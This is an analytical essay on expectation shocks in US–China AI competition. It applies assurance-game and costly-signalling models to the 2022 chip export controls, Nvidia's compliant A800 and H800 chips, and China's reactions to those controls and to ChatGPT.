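# Expectation shocks in US–China AI competition since ChatGPT

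## How news about a rival can change the decision to race

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and people in both countries often describe the rivalry between them as a race. Each side has to estimate how fast the other is moving and what it intends. The evidence for such estimates is thin, so a single event can shift them abruptly. An event that does this is an expectation shock. Five stand out since 2022:

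- October 7, 2022: The US Commerce Department restricts sales to China of advanced chips and of the machines that make them.
- November 30, 2022: The American company OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot open to the public.
- November 19, 2024: The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress and cannot make policy, calls for a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence.
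- January 20, 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a model that anyone can download.
- July 2026: Another Chinese company, Moonshot, releases Kimi K3.

The export controls came about eight weeks before ChatGPT, so nobody in Washington designed them as a response to it.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organization RAND, define it as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, use several definitions, most of which combine human-level performance, a broad range of tasks and some autonomy.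 Superintelligence is AI far more capable than AGI. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run models, and it comes mostly from advanced chips. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and an open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Racing means putting speed ahead of safety or cooperation in order to beat a rival, so a country can spend heavily on AI without racing.

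Beliefs about pace concern how far ahead or behind the rival is and how fast it is moving, while beliefs about intent concern whether it means to race, hold the other side back or show restraint. A government may think its rival is two years behind and desperate to win, or level with it and content to go slowly. A new model is mostly evidence about pace, whereas an export ban is mostly evidence about intent. Governments can base policy on either kind of belief even when it is wrong. Karl Mueller makes this point in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, arguing that even if AGI could never disarm a nuclear power, a government that feared its rival was close to that ability might attack to prevent it.

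### The assurance game

Game theorists have a standard model for a choice that hinges on what the other side will do. It comes from a story of Rousseau's about hunters who can trap a stag together, but who get nothing if one of them runs off after a rabbit. The political scientist Robert Jervis applied the story to arms competition. In the version that Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, sets out, every state ranks the outcomes in the same order: mutual disarmament, then a high level of arms while others have none, then an arms race, and last of all standing disarmed among armed rivals. The usual names for this are the assurance game and the stag hunt. For a government deciding whether to race in AI, the payoffs to itself might look like this:

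| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint then yields 4p on average, and racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is the better choice when

4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p),

which simplifies to p ≥ 2/3. That is the threshold probability, the lowest chance of the rival's restraint at which restraint is still one's own best choice. It is uncomfortably high. A government can prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, think its rival more likely than not to hold back, and still do best by racing.

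The threshold depends on two gaps in the table. A side that restrains while its rival races loses 2 compared with racing too, and a side that restrains alongside a restrained rival gains 1 compared with exploiting it. The threshold is the possible loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3. Other payoffs give very different thresholds. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies the same game to superintelligence, calling it a "trust dilemma," and illustrates it with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. These put the threshold at 1/9, so low that hardly any news could set off a race. Katzke and Futerman justify the large premium on restraint by arguing that a race would risk war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and the end of liberal democracy at home. They add that their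 analysis also holds for a milder preference for restraint. This is true in that neither side would gain by abandoning mutual restraint alone, but the trust required rises quickly as the premium shrinks.

### News of intent and news of pace

A government that starts at p = 0.75 narrowly chooses restraint, which is worth 3 to it, over racing, which is worth 2.75. Then it learns something that is twice as likely to come from a racing rival as from a restrained one, such as a leaked budget for a secret program. The odds that the rival is restrained fall from 3 to 1 to 3 to 2, which makes p = 0.6. Restraint is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so the government switches, although nothing about its own position has changed. News only one and a half times as likely to come from a racing rival would lower p to exactly 2/3, where the two options are worth the same.

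News about the rival's pace changes the payoffs but not p. If the rival turns out to be much closer than anyone had thought, restraining alone would mean falling badly behind, and its payoff would drop from 0 to −2. The threshold then rises to 0.8, so a belief of 0.75 no longer supports restraint. If the government instead discovers that it is far ahead, restraining alone might preserve part of its lead, for a payoff of 1, and the threshold would fall to 0.5. The government could then keep restraining even if the bad news about intent lowered p to 0.6.

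The same fact about pace can therefore push the two countries in opposite directions. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a fuller model in which the gap in capability sets each state's chance of reaching superintelligence first, and a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system. If the winner takes everything and uncertainty about the technology is moderate, two states at exact parity will each join a pause once they consider catastrophe about 0.76 times as bad as victory is good. If the gap instead gives the leader a 73 percent chance of winning, the leader will join a pause however little weight it gives catastrophe, while the laggard's threshold roughly doubles, to 1.57. Below that threshold, the leader pauses and the laggard has an incentive to race, a situation that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

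People follow this arithmetic only loosely. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports an experiment in which students in Barcelona played stag hunts for small sums. In one version the payoffs were 90, 80, 70 and 50 pesetas, which is the 4, 3, 2, 0 game on another scale. When the payoff for cooperating alone was lowered from 50 to 10 and then to zero in other versions, cooperative moves fell from 40 to 35 to 29 percent. The theory predicts this decline, but the differences were too small to rule out chance in the stricter of the statistical tests.

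### Cheap talk and costly signals

If beliefs about intent matter this much, governments will try to influence them, and the easiest way is to make a promise. Such a promise is cheap talk, a statement that proves little because making it has no direct consequences for the speaker. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that players can have a reason to make such promises whatever they plan to do. In the table above, a government that plans to race gets 3 if its rival shows restraint and 2 if it doesn't, so it has as much reason to promise restraint as an honest government does. Its rival therefore can't tell from the promise whether it plans to race.

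Charness tested this by letting one player in each pair announce an intended move in a written note. In the 4, 3, 2, 0 game, both players cooperated in 84 percent of rounds with notes and 21 percent without, a far larger effect than Aumann's logic would suggest. Then the students played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Senders promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time, but players cooperated only 10 percent of the time. The notes helped only in the game where both players wanted the same outcome. A government cannot tell from a promise alone which of the two games its rival is playing. The students' stakes were also far lower than a government's, at less than a dollar a round.

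A costly signal is an act that reveals a government's intent because it would be too costly for a government without that intent. Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. Leaders tie their hands when they make a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking, and they sink costs when they do something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops. In a 2023 brief, CSET, a Georgetown University think tank on technology and security, added costs that come later and costs that the sender can recoup over time. Its AI examples include public commitments to test models, large investments in testing facilities, continuing verification of AI systems, and spending on models that are easier to interpret.

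With these payoffs, an honest government can distinguish itself from a dishonest one by accepting a loss that the dishonest one would not. Assume that both sides will race unless one persuades the other that it means to hold back. An honest government that succeeds moves from mutual racing (2) to mutual restraint (4), a gain of 2. A government that intends to race regardless moves from mutual racing (2) to racing alone (3), a gain of 1. An act that lowers a government's payoff by 1.5 is therefore worthwhile only for the honest one. This fits the general condition in Kydd (2000), *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, that states can reassure each other if the trustworthy ones will take greater risks for cooperation than the untrustworthy ones. But if racing alone is worth 5, as it might be to a government that expects AGI to bring military dominance, the deceiver gains 3 and will accept any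 loss that the honest government would, so no such act can distinguish them.

That problem is close to the center of *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive government could accept large costs today, wait until it held overwhelming power, and then break its word. Sums that look painful now might be trivial once advanced AI had transformed the economy. Even a sincere signal is reliable only for a limited time, because intentions can change as new leaders take office or power tempts the current ones. Patell and Guest are less pessimistic about the realistic case, in which partial reassurance may be enough because the adversary doubts that such dominance is possible.

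### Why a defensive act can look aggressive

Governments also send signals unintentionally. Jervis defines the security dilemma as the problem that many of the ways a state tries to make itself more secure make other states less secure. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that size could also raid German trade and cut off German colonies, whatever Britain intended.

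The dilemma becomes a spiral when governments fail to see it. A government that knows its own aims are defensive tends to assume that its rival knows this too. When the rival objects or arms in reply, the government concludes that the rival must be aggressive, since an innocent country would have had nothing to fear. Jervis finds this reasoning in the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that felt the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues. In the game, a defensive step by one side lowers the other's p, the other reacts, and the reaction lowers the first side's p, even if neither side wanted a race.

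Jervis argues that the security dilemma is milder when defense has the advantage over offense and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. A data center for medical research may hold the same chips as one for weapons design.

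Sympathy for the rival's fears can also go too far. British leaders in the 1930s, who blamed the First World War partly on misunderstanding, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Officials also do not always consider restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It recommended that Britain build, after comparing the cases where Britain built alone, Russia built alone and both built, but not the case where neither did.

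### Where the model breaks down

Roussel and colleagues concede that treating countries as single actors leaves out the contests inside each one, such as the American election cycle, which can reward short-term decisions that harm the country later. Abraham and colleagues describe several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers. A company may release a model to beat a domestic competitor, and a foreign government may still take the release as evidence of national strategy. For example, Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as a measure of American state power.

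The calculation also assumes that a government's own choice doesn't affect p. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a country that refrains from racing makes its opponents substantially less likely to race. If that is right, the government at p = 0.6 should consider how p would change once the rival had seen it hold back, because the new value might be above the threshold. The rival would have to observe the restraint and believe it, so the government would still need a credible way to signal it.

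The argument fails if a country prefers to race whatever its rival does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and beliefs about the rival's restraint do not matter. Suppose that reaching AGI first is worth 10 more than coming second, and that racing against a restrained rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent. The advantage from racing is then worth 2. The payoffs in Abraham and colleagues imply that restraint is the better choice only if the probability of the rival's restraint exceeds a threshold, which equals this advantage divided by the harm that both countries suffer from AGI developed in haste. If the harm is 3, the threshold is 2/3, the same as in the table above. If the harm is below 2, the threshold exceeds 1, so a country would race even if it were certain that its rival would not.

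The game the two countries are playing thus depends on how dangerous their leaders think a race would be. In a 2026 forum essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance that a newly built superintelligence escapes control is high enough. The threshold is 10 percent for a leader who considers that catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good, and 50 percent for one who considers them equal in size.

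## The October 2022 chip export controls as a signal of American intent

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department branch that licenses exports, issued a rule to keep the best AI chips out of China and stop China from making its own. Sellers now needed a license to ship advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to anyone in China. They also needed one for the machines that make advanced chips and for the parts a Chinese toolmaker would need to build such machines. "US persons," a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and American companies, now needed a license to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if the goods involved fell outside American export law.

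The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), set a "presumption of denial" for most license applications, which made the license requirement close to a ban. The limits for factories covered logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometers and below (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips), short-term memory of 18 nanometers and below, and flash memory with 128 layers or more. The rule also reached well beyond American goods, so a factory in Taiwan that relied on American tools or software needed Washington's permission to make a restricted chip for a Chinese customer. According to Matt Sheehan's analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (2022), almost every part of the world's chip supply chain has significant American inputs.

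### The chip thresholds and how Nvidia stayed below them

The chip ban applied only to chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a score of 4,800, which the bureau calculated by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation, so that coarse and precise arithmetic were on one scale. A chip reaches that score with 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits. The second limit was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. This exempted powerful gaming chips, which work mostly alone, whereas developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another.

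Nvidia's A100, then one of the company's main AI chips, scored about 4,990 on the first measure and exactly 600 on the second. To sell it in China, Nvidia had to lower only one of these numbers, and it chose the second. Jane Lanhee Lee (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that Chinese sellers were soon advertising the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia confirmed the new product and said that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. An industry analyst told Lee that it looked like a repackaged A100, though the slower links were a real handicap in a data center with thousands of chips. Nvidia had about $400 million in quarterly sales at stake. It modified its newer chip, the H100, in a similar way, according to Fortune (2023). DeepSeek later used the resulting chip, the H800.

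The bureau closed this gap on October 17, 2023. Officials had concluded that the chips made for China could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability," as CSET explains, so they dropped the limit on link speed. A chip was now banned if its computing score, now called total processing performance, reached 4,800, whatever its link speed. Nvidia had slowed the A800's links but not its computing speed, so the chip failed the new test.

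Chinese buyers could still have bought a larger number of weaker chips that each scored below 4,800. To prevent this, the bureau added a measure called performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A data-center chip that scored at least 1,600 now fell under the ban if its density was 5.92 or more. The research firm Rhodium Group's *All In* notes that this threshold is just below the A100's density of 6.04. If Nvidia had cut the A100 in half, each half would have scored only about 2,495, but its density would still have been 6.04, so the ban would have covered it. A designer could have avoided the ban by spreading the same performance over the A100's full area, for a density of about 3, but the seller would still have had to notify the bureau and wait up to 25 days before shipping to China.

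The revision extended the chip controls to 43 more countries and to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It also put two Chinese designers of AI chips, Biren and Moore Threads, under special restrictions. Rhodium Group read these changes as a warning to the world's chip designers not to bother developing products for China, because the rules would eventually restrict those products too.

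### Washington's reasons

The official reasons for the controls were military. The Bureau of Industry and Security said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous weapons, design nuclear and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its own citizens. It also cited "military-civil fusion," China's policy of putting civilian technology at the service of its armed forces. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the controls kept a "clear focus on military applications" when she announced the 2023 revision in the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*.

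President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had given a broader rationale three weeks before the rule. In a speech that the White House published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that the United States had long tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but that in foundational ones such as advanced chips it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible." He added that the sanctions imposed on Russia that year had shown that export controls could impose costs on an adversary and, over time, degrade its forces. The goal of the largest possible lead suggests that the United States wanted to do more than keep its chips out of Chinese missiles.

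In *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the rule as the start of a policy of strangling large parts of China's technology industry, "strangling with an intent to kill." Allen counted four restrictions, each blocking a way around the one before. China could not buy the best AI chips. If it tried to design its own, it would lack American design software and access to foreign factories to make them. If it tried to build the factories, it would lack the machines, and if it tried to build the machines, it would lack the parts. Allen argued that a ban on chips alone would have handed Nvidia's Chinese customers to its Chinese competitors.

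This was a supporter's description, and Allen also explained why a narrower rule might not have worked. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution. The university kept building some of the world's best supercomputers with those processors, which shell companies bought on the military's behalf. On this view, only a countrywide ban could keep chips from the military. But Allen also expected the administration to hold its thresholds constant while chips elsewhere improved, so that China would fall further behind each year. That approach follows more readily from Sullivan's speech than from a concern about particular weapons.

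### Reactions in China

Beijing's public response was muted at first. The rule came nine days before the Communist Party's 20th congress, and *China Responds to Chip Export Controls*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, observed that nobody in China then had an interest in highlighting a setback to one of the party's main goals. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of "overstretching" the concept of national security to "wantonly hobble Chinese enterprises," and warned of damage to the world economy.

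The industry ministry seems to have been more alarmed in private. *A Bombshell For U.S.-China Tech Relations*, by ChinaTalk's founder, Jordan Schneider, cites a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, of meetings between ministry officials and chip executives. The officials seemed uncertain and confused, and they assured the executives that domestic demand would keep their companies going, even though the companies had just lost their suppliers.

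In his report to the congress on October 16, Xi Jinping called several times for self-reliance in science and technology and promised "breakthroughs in core technologies in key fields." The speech is weak evidence that the rule changed anyone's mind, even though he gave it soon after the rule was issued, because party officials draft such reports over many months and Xi had been using similar language for years.

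Commentators disagreed about how much damage the controls would do. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, wrote that America was "running out of moves" and that China should simply keep developing. He attributed the controls to a fear that China's economy would overtake America's within ten years. Larry Lang, an economist in Hong Kong, compared the controls to an American campaign against Japan's chip industry in 1985 and predicted that China's huge market would defeat them. One reader asked Lang whether a market could produce technology. A popular chip-industry account on the social network WeChat was less confident than Hu or Lang. It advised factories to retreat to older kinds of chips, which they could make with Chinese machines and materials, and to avoid America's "honey trap."

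China's chip companies said little. Their trade association said it was "troubled" by the use of national security to justify discriminatory trade policy, and warned of lost trust and goodwill. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and the memory makers YMTC and CXMT did not respond when Reuters asked for comment. The companies' purchases are better evidence of what they believed. According to Allen, Chinese buyers had been ordering far more chipmaking equipment than they needed even before the rule, because they expected the United States to cut them off.

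Some observers outside China predicted a bigger jolt. *China faces its 'Sputnik' moment as US export curbs deal a blow* (2022), an October 13 Reuters analysis carried by Inquirer Business, reported that experts expected a "Sputnik" moment for the country's chipmakers. Economists at Citi compared the likely effect to the surge in American research after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The comparison is loose, since Sputnik showed how fast a rival was advancing, not what it intended. But the export rule did remind China how much it depended on the United States.

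### How much Beijing already believed

Beijing had reached its conclusion about American intent in 2018, four years before the controls, according to CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*. ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, had sold products containing American chips to Iran in breach of US sanctions. It pleaded guilty, paid a $1.2 billion fine in 2017 and then broke the terms of the settlement. In April 2018 Washington barred it from buying American chips. Production stopped, and within months a profitable company was close to bankruptcy, until President Trump rescued it at Xi's personal request.

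CSIS cites several developments as evidence that this was the turning point. In July 2018 the science ministry's newspaper began a series on 35 technologies for which China depended on foreign suppliers, seven of them directly related to chips. Chinese leaders started to treat that dependence as a threat to national security. In a speech to senior lawmakers, an official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called the ZTE ban a disaster to avoid repeating, and in 2020 Xi compared the need for technological independence to the project that gave China nuclear weapons. In 2019 the central government added $35 billion to the national chip fund, which had received an initial $21 billion in 2014. Companies stockpiled so heavily that foreign suppliers began to speak of "non-market demand." A senior US official told CSIS that on a scale of one to ten, China's drive to remove American technology from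 its supply chain "was already an eleven" before October 2022.

In the assurance game, this history matters because the effect of bad news depends on what Chinese leaders already believed. Suppose that after the ZTE crisis they put the chance of American restraint at 20 percent, below the two-thirds threshold in the earlier example. News four times as likely to come from a hostile government as from a restrained one would lower their estimate to about 6 percent but would not change their decision. If they had started at 80 percent, the same news would have lowered it to 50 percent, below the threshold. CSIS in effect argues that their estimate was already low.

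This argument calls for caution because it suits defenders of the controls. If China was going to pursue self-sufficiency regardless, the rule did not provoke that effort, and the official who supplied the "eleven" had an interest in believing so. The goal also predates the ZTE case. A 2015 roadmap for the industrial plan Made in China 2025 already aimed to replace imports in key industries. But the evidence of stockpiling and spending does not depend on anyone's testimony, and it is hard to explain unless Chinese leaders expected further bans.

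The ZTE ban punished one company for specific offenses, and a phone call between presidents helped to end it, so a Chinese official could reasonably have concluded that American pressure was dangerous but negotiable. The 2022 rule applied to the whole country, and no company could escape it through good behavior. CSIS itself accepts that the timing, breadth and sophistication of the controls surprised Beijing, and Schneider thought that the Chinese system appeared "blindsided." Nvidia and its competitor AMD had disclosed by September 1 that they could no longer freely sell their best chips to China, but the rule added restrictions on factories, parts and people. It therefore probably changed Chinese beliefs about how far Washington would go, and for how long, more than beliefs about whether Washington was hostile. Matthew Reynolds, writing a few weeks later in CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor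 Export Controls*, likewise expected the rule to confirm a belief in American containment that dated back at least to the cases of ZTE and the phone maker Huawei.

### What China did differently afterward

If the rule had changed little, Chinese behavior should have continued as before, and in some respects it did. Beijing brought a case at the World Trade Organization and reportedly considered more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion) in new chip subsidies. The subsidy plan is poor evidence of a Sputnik moment, because Beijing had not announced it and by January 2023 Bloomberg was reporting that it was on hold.

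China's retaliation was a clearer break with its response to ZTE, after which it had concentrated on making itself less vulnerable. In 2023 the government opened a cybersecurity review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, and then banned some of its products. It also restricted exports of gallium, germanium and graphite, which chip and battery makers need. Xi had already called for the means to retaliate in April 2020, when he said that China should make international supply chains more dependent on it as a deterrent.

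The Chinese government also reorganized its chip program, reportedly putting Huawei at the head of a new self-reliance effort with SMIC and two equipment makers in March 2023, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. This looks like a response to the American rule, but Japan and the Netherlands also announced equipment controls that month, so the rule was not the only pressure. Parts of the industry had also begun pursuing self-reliance much earlier. By May 2021, YMTC had spent two years working to remove American suppliers, with more than 800 people on the project full time.

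The best-known result came on August 29, 2023, when Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro during a visit to China by Raimondo. SMIC had made the smartphone's main chip at 7 nanometers, well past the limit Washington had tried to impose on Chinese factories. State media declared that American "extreme suppression" had failed. But SMIC had been working on this process since at least early 2020 and was selling simpler 7-nanometer chips for mining cryptocurrency by July 2022. The phone therefore shows that the rule did not stop work already under way, but not that the rule inspired it. Meanwhile YMTC, which had depended on American equipment, had to abandon plans for its most advanced memory chip, at least for a time.

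A phone chip is also much easier to make than an AI chip, chiefly because it is smaller. Rhodium Group compares two chips that a Taiwanese factory made at 7 nanometers. A wafer holds about 600 copies of an Apple phone chip but only 66 of the A100. If 20 random defects each ruin one chip, 97 percent of the phone chips survive, compared with 70 percent of the A100s. Huawei's phone was therefore good evidence of SMIC's skill but weaker evidence that China could soon replace Nvidia.

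### What the cost revealed

The rule was expected to cost American companies sales, but those losses are a costly signal of the government's intent only if the government itself minded them. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking tools, expected to lose $250 million to $550 million in sales in one quarter and a similar amount in the next. It and two American competitors, KLA and Lam Research, each earned about 30 percent of their revenue in China.

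By imposing the controls, the United States gave up future leverage over China. Sheehan describes a long debate in Washington over whether to damage Chinese capabilities now or preserve the power to do so later. As long as Chinese companies could buy from the best foreign suppliers, they had little reason to work with inferior domestic ones, and this kept them dependent on the United States. A ban pushes them to work with domestic suppliers. There was a precedent in satellites, where the American share of exports fell from 73 percent to 25 percent in the decade after 1995, following export restrictions. A government that wanted only a bargaining chip would have kept its leverage, so the Biden administration's decision to give it up was good reason for China to believe that the United States meant to hold back Chinese chipmaking.

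In Fearon's terms, the administration sank a cost without tying its hands. The lost leverage is hard to recover, but the government can loosen the rule at any time, and Washington later allowed sales of two other Nvidia chips, the H20 and H200. China could infer a good deal about the issuing administration's intentions, but much less about those of its successors.

The cost is also weak evidence of motive, because either a government worried about missiles or one bent on keeping China down might have accepted it. Any evidence that separates the two has to come from the details of the rule. Some details fit a limited military aim. Chinese companies could still buy gaming chips and, as Schneider noted, use high-end computing in data centers abroad. Until late 2023 they could also buy the A800 and H800. These would be odd gaps in a plan to stop Chinese AI altogether, although some were mistakes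 that officials later corrected.

The restrictions on factories fit containment better. Earlier American policy had slowed the progress of China's chip industry, but this rule tried to push the industry below the level it had already reached. Allen points out that Washington denied even older equipment to SMIC's 14-nanometer plant, in an attempt to shut down that production line. The rule also threatened YMTC, whose memory chips Apple had been considering for iPhones sold in China. The bureau answered that any advanced factory could end up supplying the military. That may well be true, but if every advanced chip is potentially a military chip, then keeping chips from the army and containing the industry become the same policy, and it makes little difference to a Chinese chipmaker which one Washington intended.

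There is much less evidence of an intent to race. The rule slowed China down but did nothing to make American laboratories move faster or take fewer precautions. A longer lead can give the leader more room for caution, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Sullivan's speech called for leadership in biotechnology and clean energy as well as computing. The 2022 rule never mentions AGI and treats AI as one of several uses for powerful computers. In 2023, after ChatGPT, the bureau first justified its controls by the need to keep China from training "frontier AI models" with military uses. In the Chinese debate of October 2022, the officials and commentators whom ChinaTalk quoted talked about supply chains, factories and economic growth, and none of them mentioned AI.

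## How ChatGPT changed Chinese estimates of the American lead

Chinese commentators worried about chip factories in October 2022, but many in the Communist Party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States in key areas of AI and had perhaps passed it, a belief described in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025). ChatGPT's release that November undid much of that confidence.

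### Why China had seemed level

Chinese companies dominated world markets for facial recognition. China's share of global investment in AI startups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, the year Beijing set itself the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. *Beijing state media warns against 'excessive hype' around A.I* (Gordon, 2023) cites Stanford figures showing that China led the world in AI journal papers and citations in 2021. *ChatGPT's rise has China scrambling to catch up* (Gordon, 2023) describes another argument of the time, that China's huge population gave it an inherent advantage in training AI by supplying reams of personal data.

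China also had its own language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Baidu, the country's largest search company, had been building them since 2019, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Tracking the Race to Develop Generative AI Technologies in China*.

Most of this evidence concerned other kinds of AI. Footage from street cameras helps train facial recognition but does little for a chatbot. Singer and Sheehan write that Chinese leaders thought of AI as a set of applications, such as surveillance and factory automation, and did not yet see the potential of systems that generate text. ChatGPT showed that the paper counts were a poor guide to who would build the most important product, though it did not disprove the counts themselves.

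Singer and Sheehan also cite Beijing's crackdown on its technology companies, which began in 2020, as evidence of its confidence. Regulators fined the e-commerce giant Alibaba $2.8 billion, investigated the ride-hailing company Didi and wrote strict rules for recommendation algorithms, apparently without fear of losing ground to the United States. This interpretation is plausible, but the economy grew 8.4 percent in 2021, so the party could have thought the economy was strong enough to withstand a crackdown, whatever its view of AI.

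### From "moon landing" to Messi

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China or Hong Kong, but Chinese users found ways to reach it, and experts there quickly called it a turning point. Jiang reports in *ChatGPT is a ‘moon landing’ moment for AI, Chinese experts say* that Yuan Jinghui, founder of the startup OneFlow, said on an online panel that the leap in language ability was as important as the 1969 moon landing. Duan Yitao, chief scientist at the education company Youdao, doubted that earlier systems of the kind had contained much real AI. Other commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened in China, where the government had launched its AI plan five years earlier, according to DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

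The best-known official assessment came on March 5, 2023, from Wang Zhigang, the science and technology minister, at the opening of the annual session of China's legislature. According to the transcript in CCTV+'s *China to expand AI application scenarios to serve social, economic development* (2023), Wang said it was hard to give good answers in real time, as ChatGPT did, and that China "may still take some time to reach the level of OpenAI." He also compared building chatbots to football, which is all dribbling and shooting, though "it is not easy to be as good as Messi," as quoted in Global Times' *China has done a lot of planning, research in AI chatbots* (2023). Some foreign reports made these remarks sound like an admission of defeat. The South Korean Asia Business Daily's *ChatGTP Technology Level, Hard to Catch Up" China's Confession* quoted Wang as saying that ChatGPT was "very difficult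 to catch up" with.

The remark was still a notable concession, because a minister had said publicly that an American company was ahead in a field Beijing had made a national priority. The minister did not estimate the size of the lead.

Investors and founders were more specific about the causes of the American lead. *ChatGPT fever sparks plans for better alternatives in China* (Cheng, 2023) quotes an executive at the investment firm Sinovation Ventures on China's shortage of computing power, and the head of the AI company Megvii on America's greater funding for long-term research. Zhou Ming, who ran a startup that built language models, advised others to spend a few tens of millions of yuan on a model and find a niche rather than try to surpass OpenAI in every area. Kai-Fu Lee, Sinovation's chief executive, conceded that Chinese platforms might be less advanced but predicted that they would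 win anyway.

### The commercial rush

By mid-February 2023, Baidu, Alibaba, the online retailer JD and the security company 360 had announced or confirmed work on rivals to ChatGPT. Alibaba's research arm reportedly raised its registered capital from 10 million to 300 million yuan. Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, pledged $50 million to build a Chinese OpenAI. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in a recorded demonstration in mid-March, and SenseTime and Alibaba presented theirs on successive days in April.

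The first comparisons with ChatGPT were unflattering to Baidu's Ernie Bot. In a post that spread widely on Chinese social media, a user asked both chatbots for the best age for a woman to marry. ChatGPT answered that it depended on culture and circumstances, while Ernie Bot said 20 to 25 and added that a woman's value would fall "day by day" afterward. Baidu later said that an improved version outperformed OpenAI's model in Chinese.

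A year after ChatGPT's release, China had more than 100 large language models. Pan reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT took the AI world by storm a year ago* that the country was still trying to catch up and that a shortage of advanced chips was holding it back. Many companies had entered the market, but the number of models doesn't measure how close the best one was to the frontier.

Share prices rose faster than companies brought out products. By February 8, 2023, shares in Beijing Haitian Ruisheng had gained 217 percent since the start of the year, those in the handwriting-recognition company Hanwang as much as 129 percent, and those in the facial-recognition company CloudWalk 128 percent, according to Kitco's *Chinese state media, AI companies warn of risks in ChatGPT stock frenzy* (2023). CloudWalk then announced that it had earned no revenue from ChatGPT products.

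These raw gains include the effect of whatever else lifted the market that winter. An event study removes some of those other influences by comparing a share's actual return with the return expected without the event. Chinese investors can question listed companies on public online platforms, and shares returned more than expected around the first question about ChatGPT, before the company replied. When companies replied, the gains were largest for those that described investments in the technology.

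Investors bought shares in Chinese AI companies after ChatGPT's release, probably because OpenAI had left those companies a market of more than a billion people. The buying suggests that investors did not take ChatGPT mainly as proof that Chinese companies had fallen behind. They could still have believed in a large American lead while expecting Baidu to profit at home.

### What the government did

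Beijing blocked ChatGPT's website and reportedly told Tencent and Alibaba not to offer access to it. State media called the chatbot a potential "helping hand" for the US government. The press also tried to cool the market. The *Securities Times* ran a front-page warning in February, and in April the *Economic Daily* reported "signs of a valuation bubble" in a sector with few products to sell.

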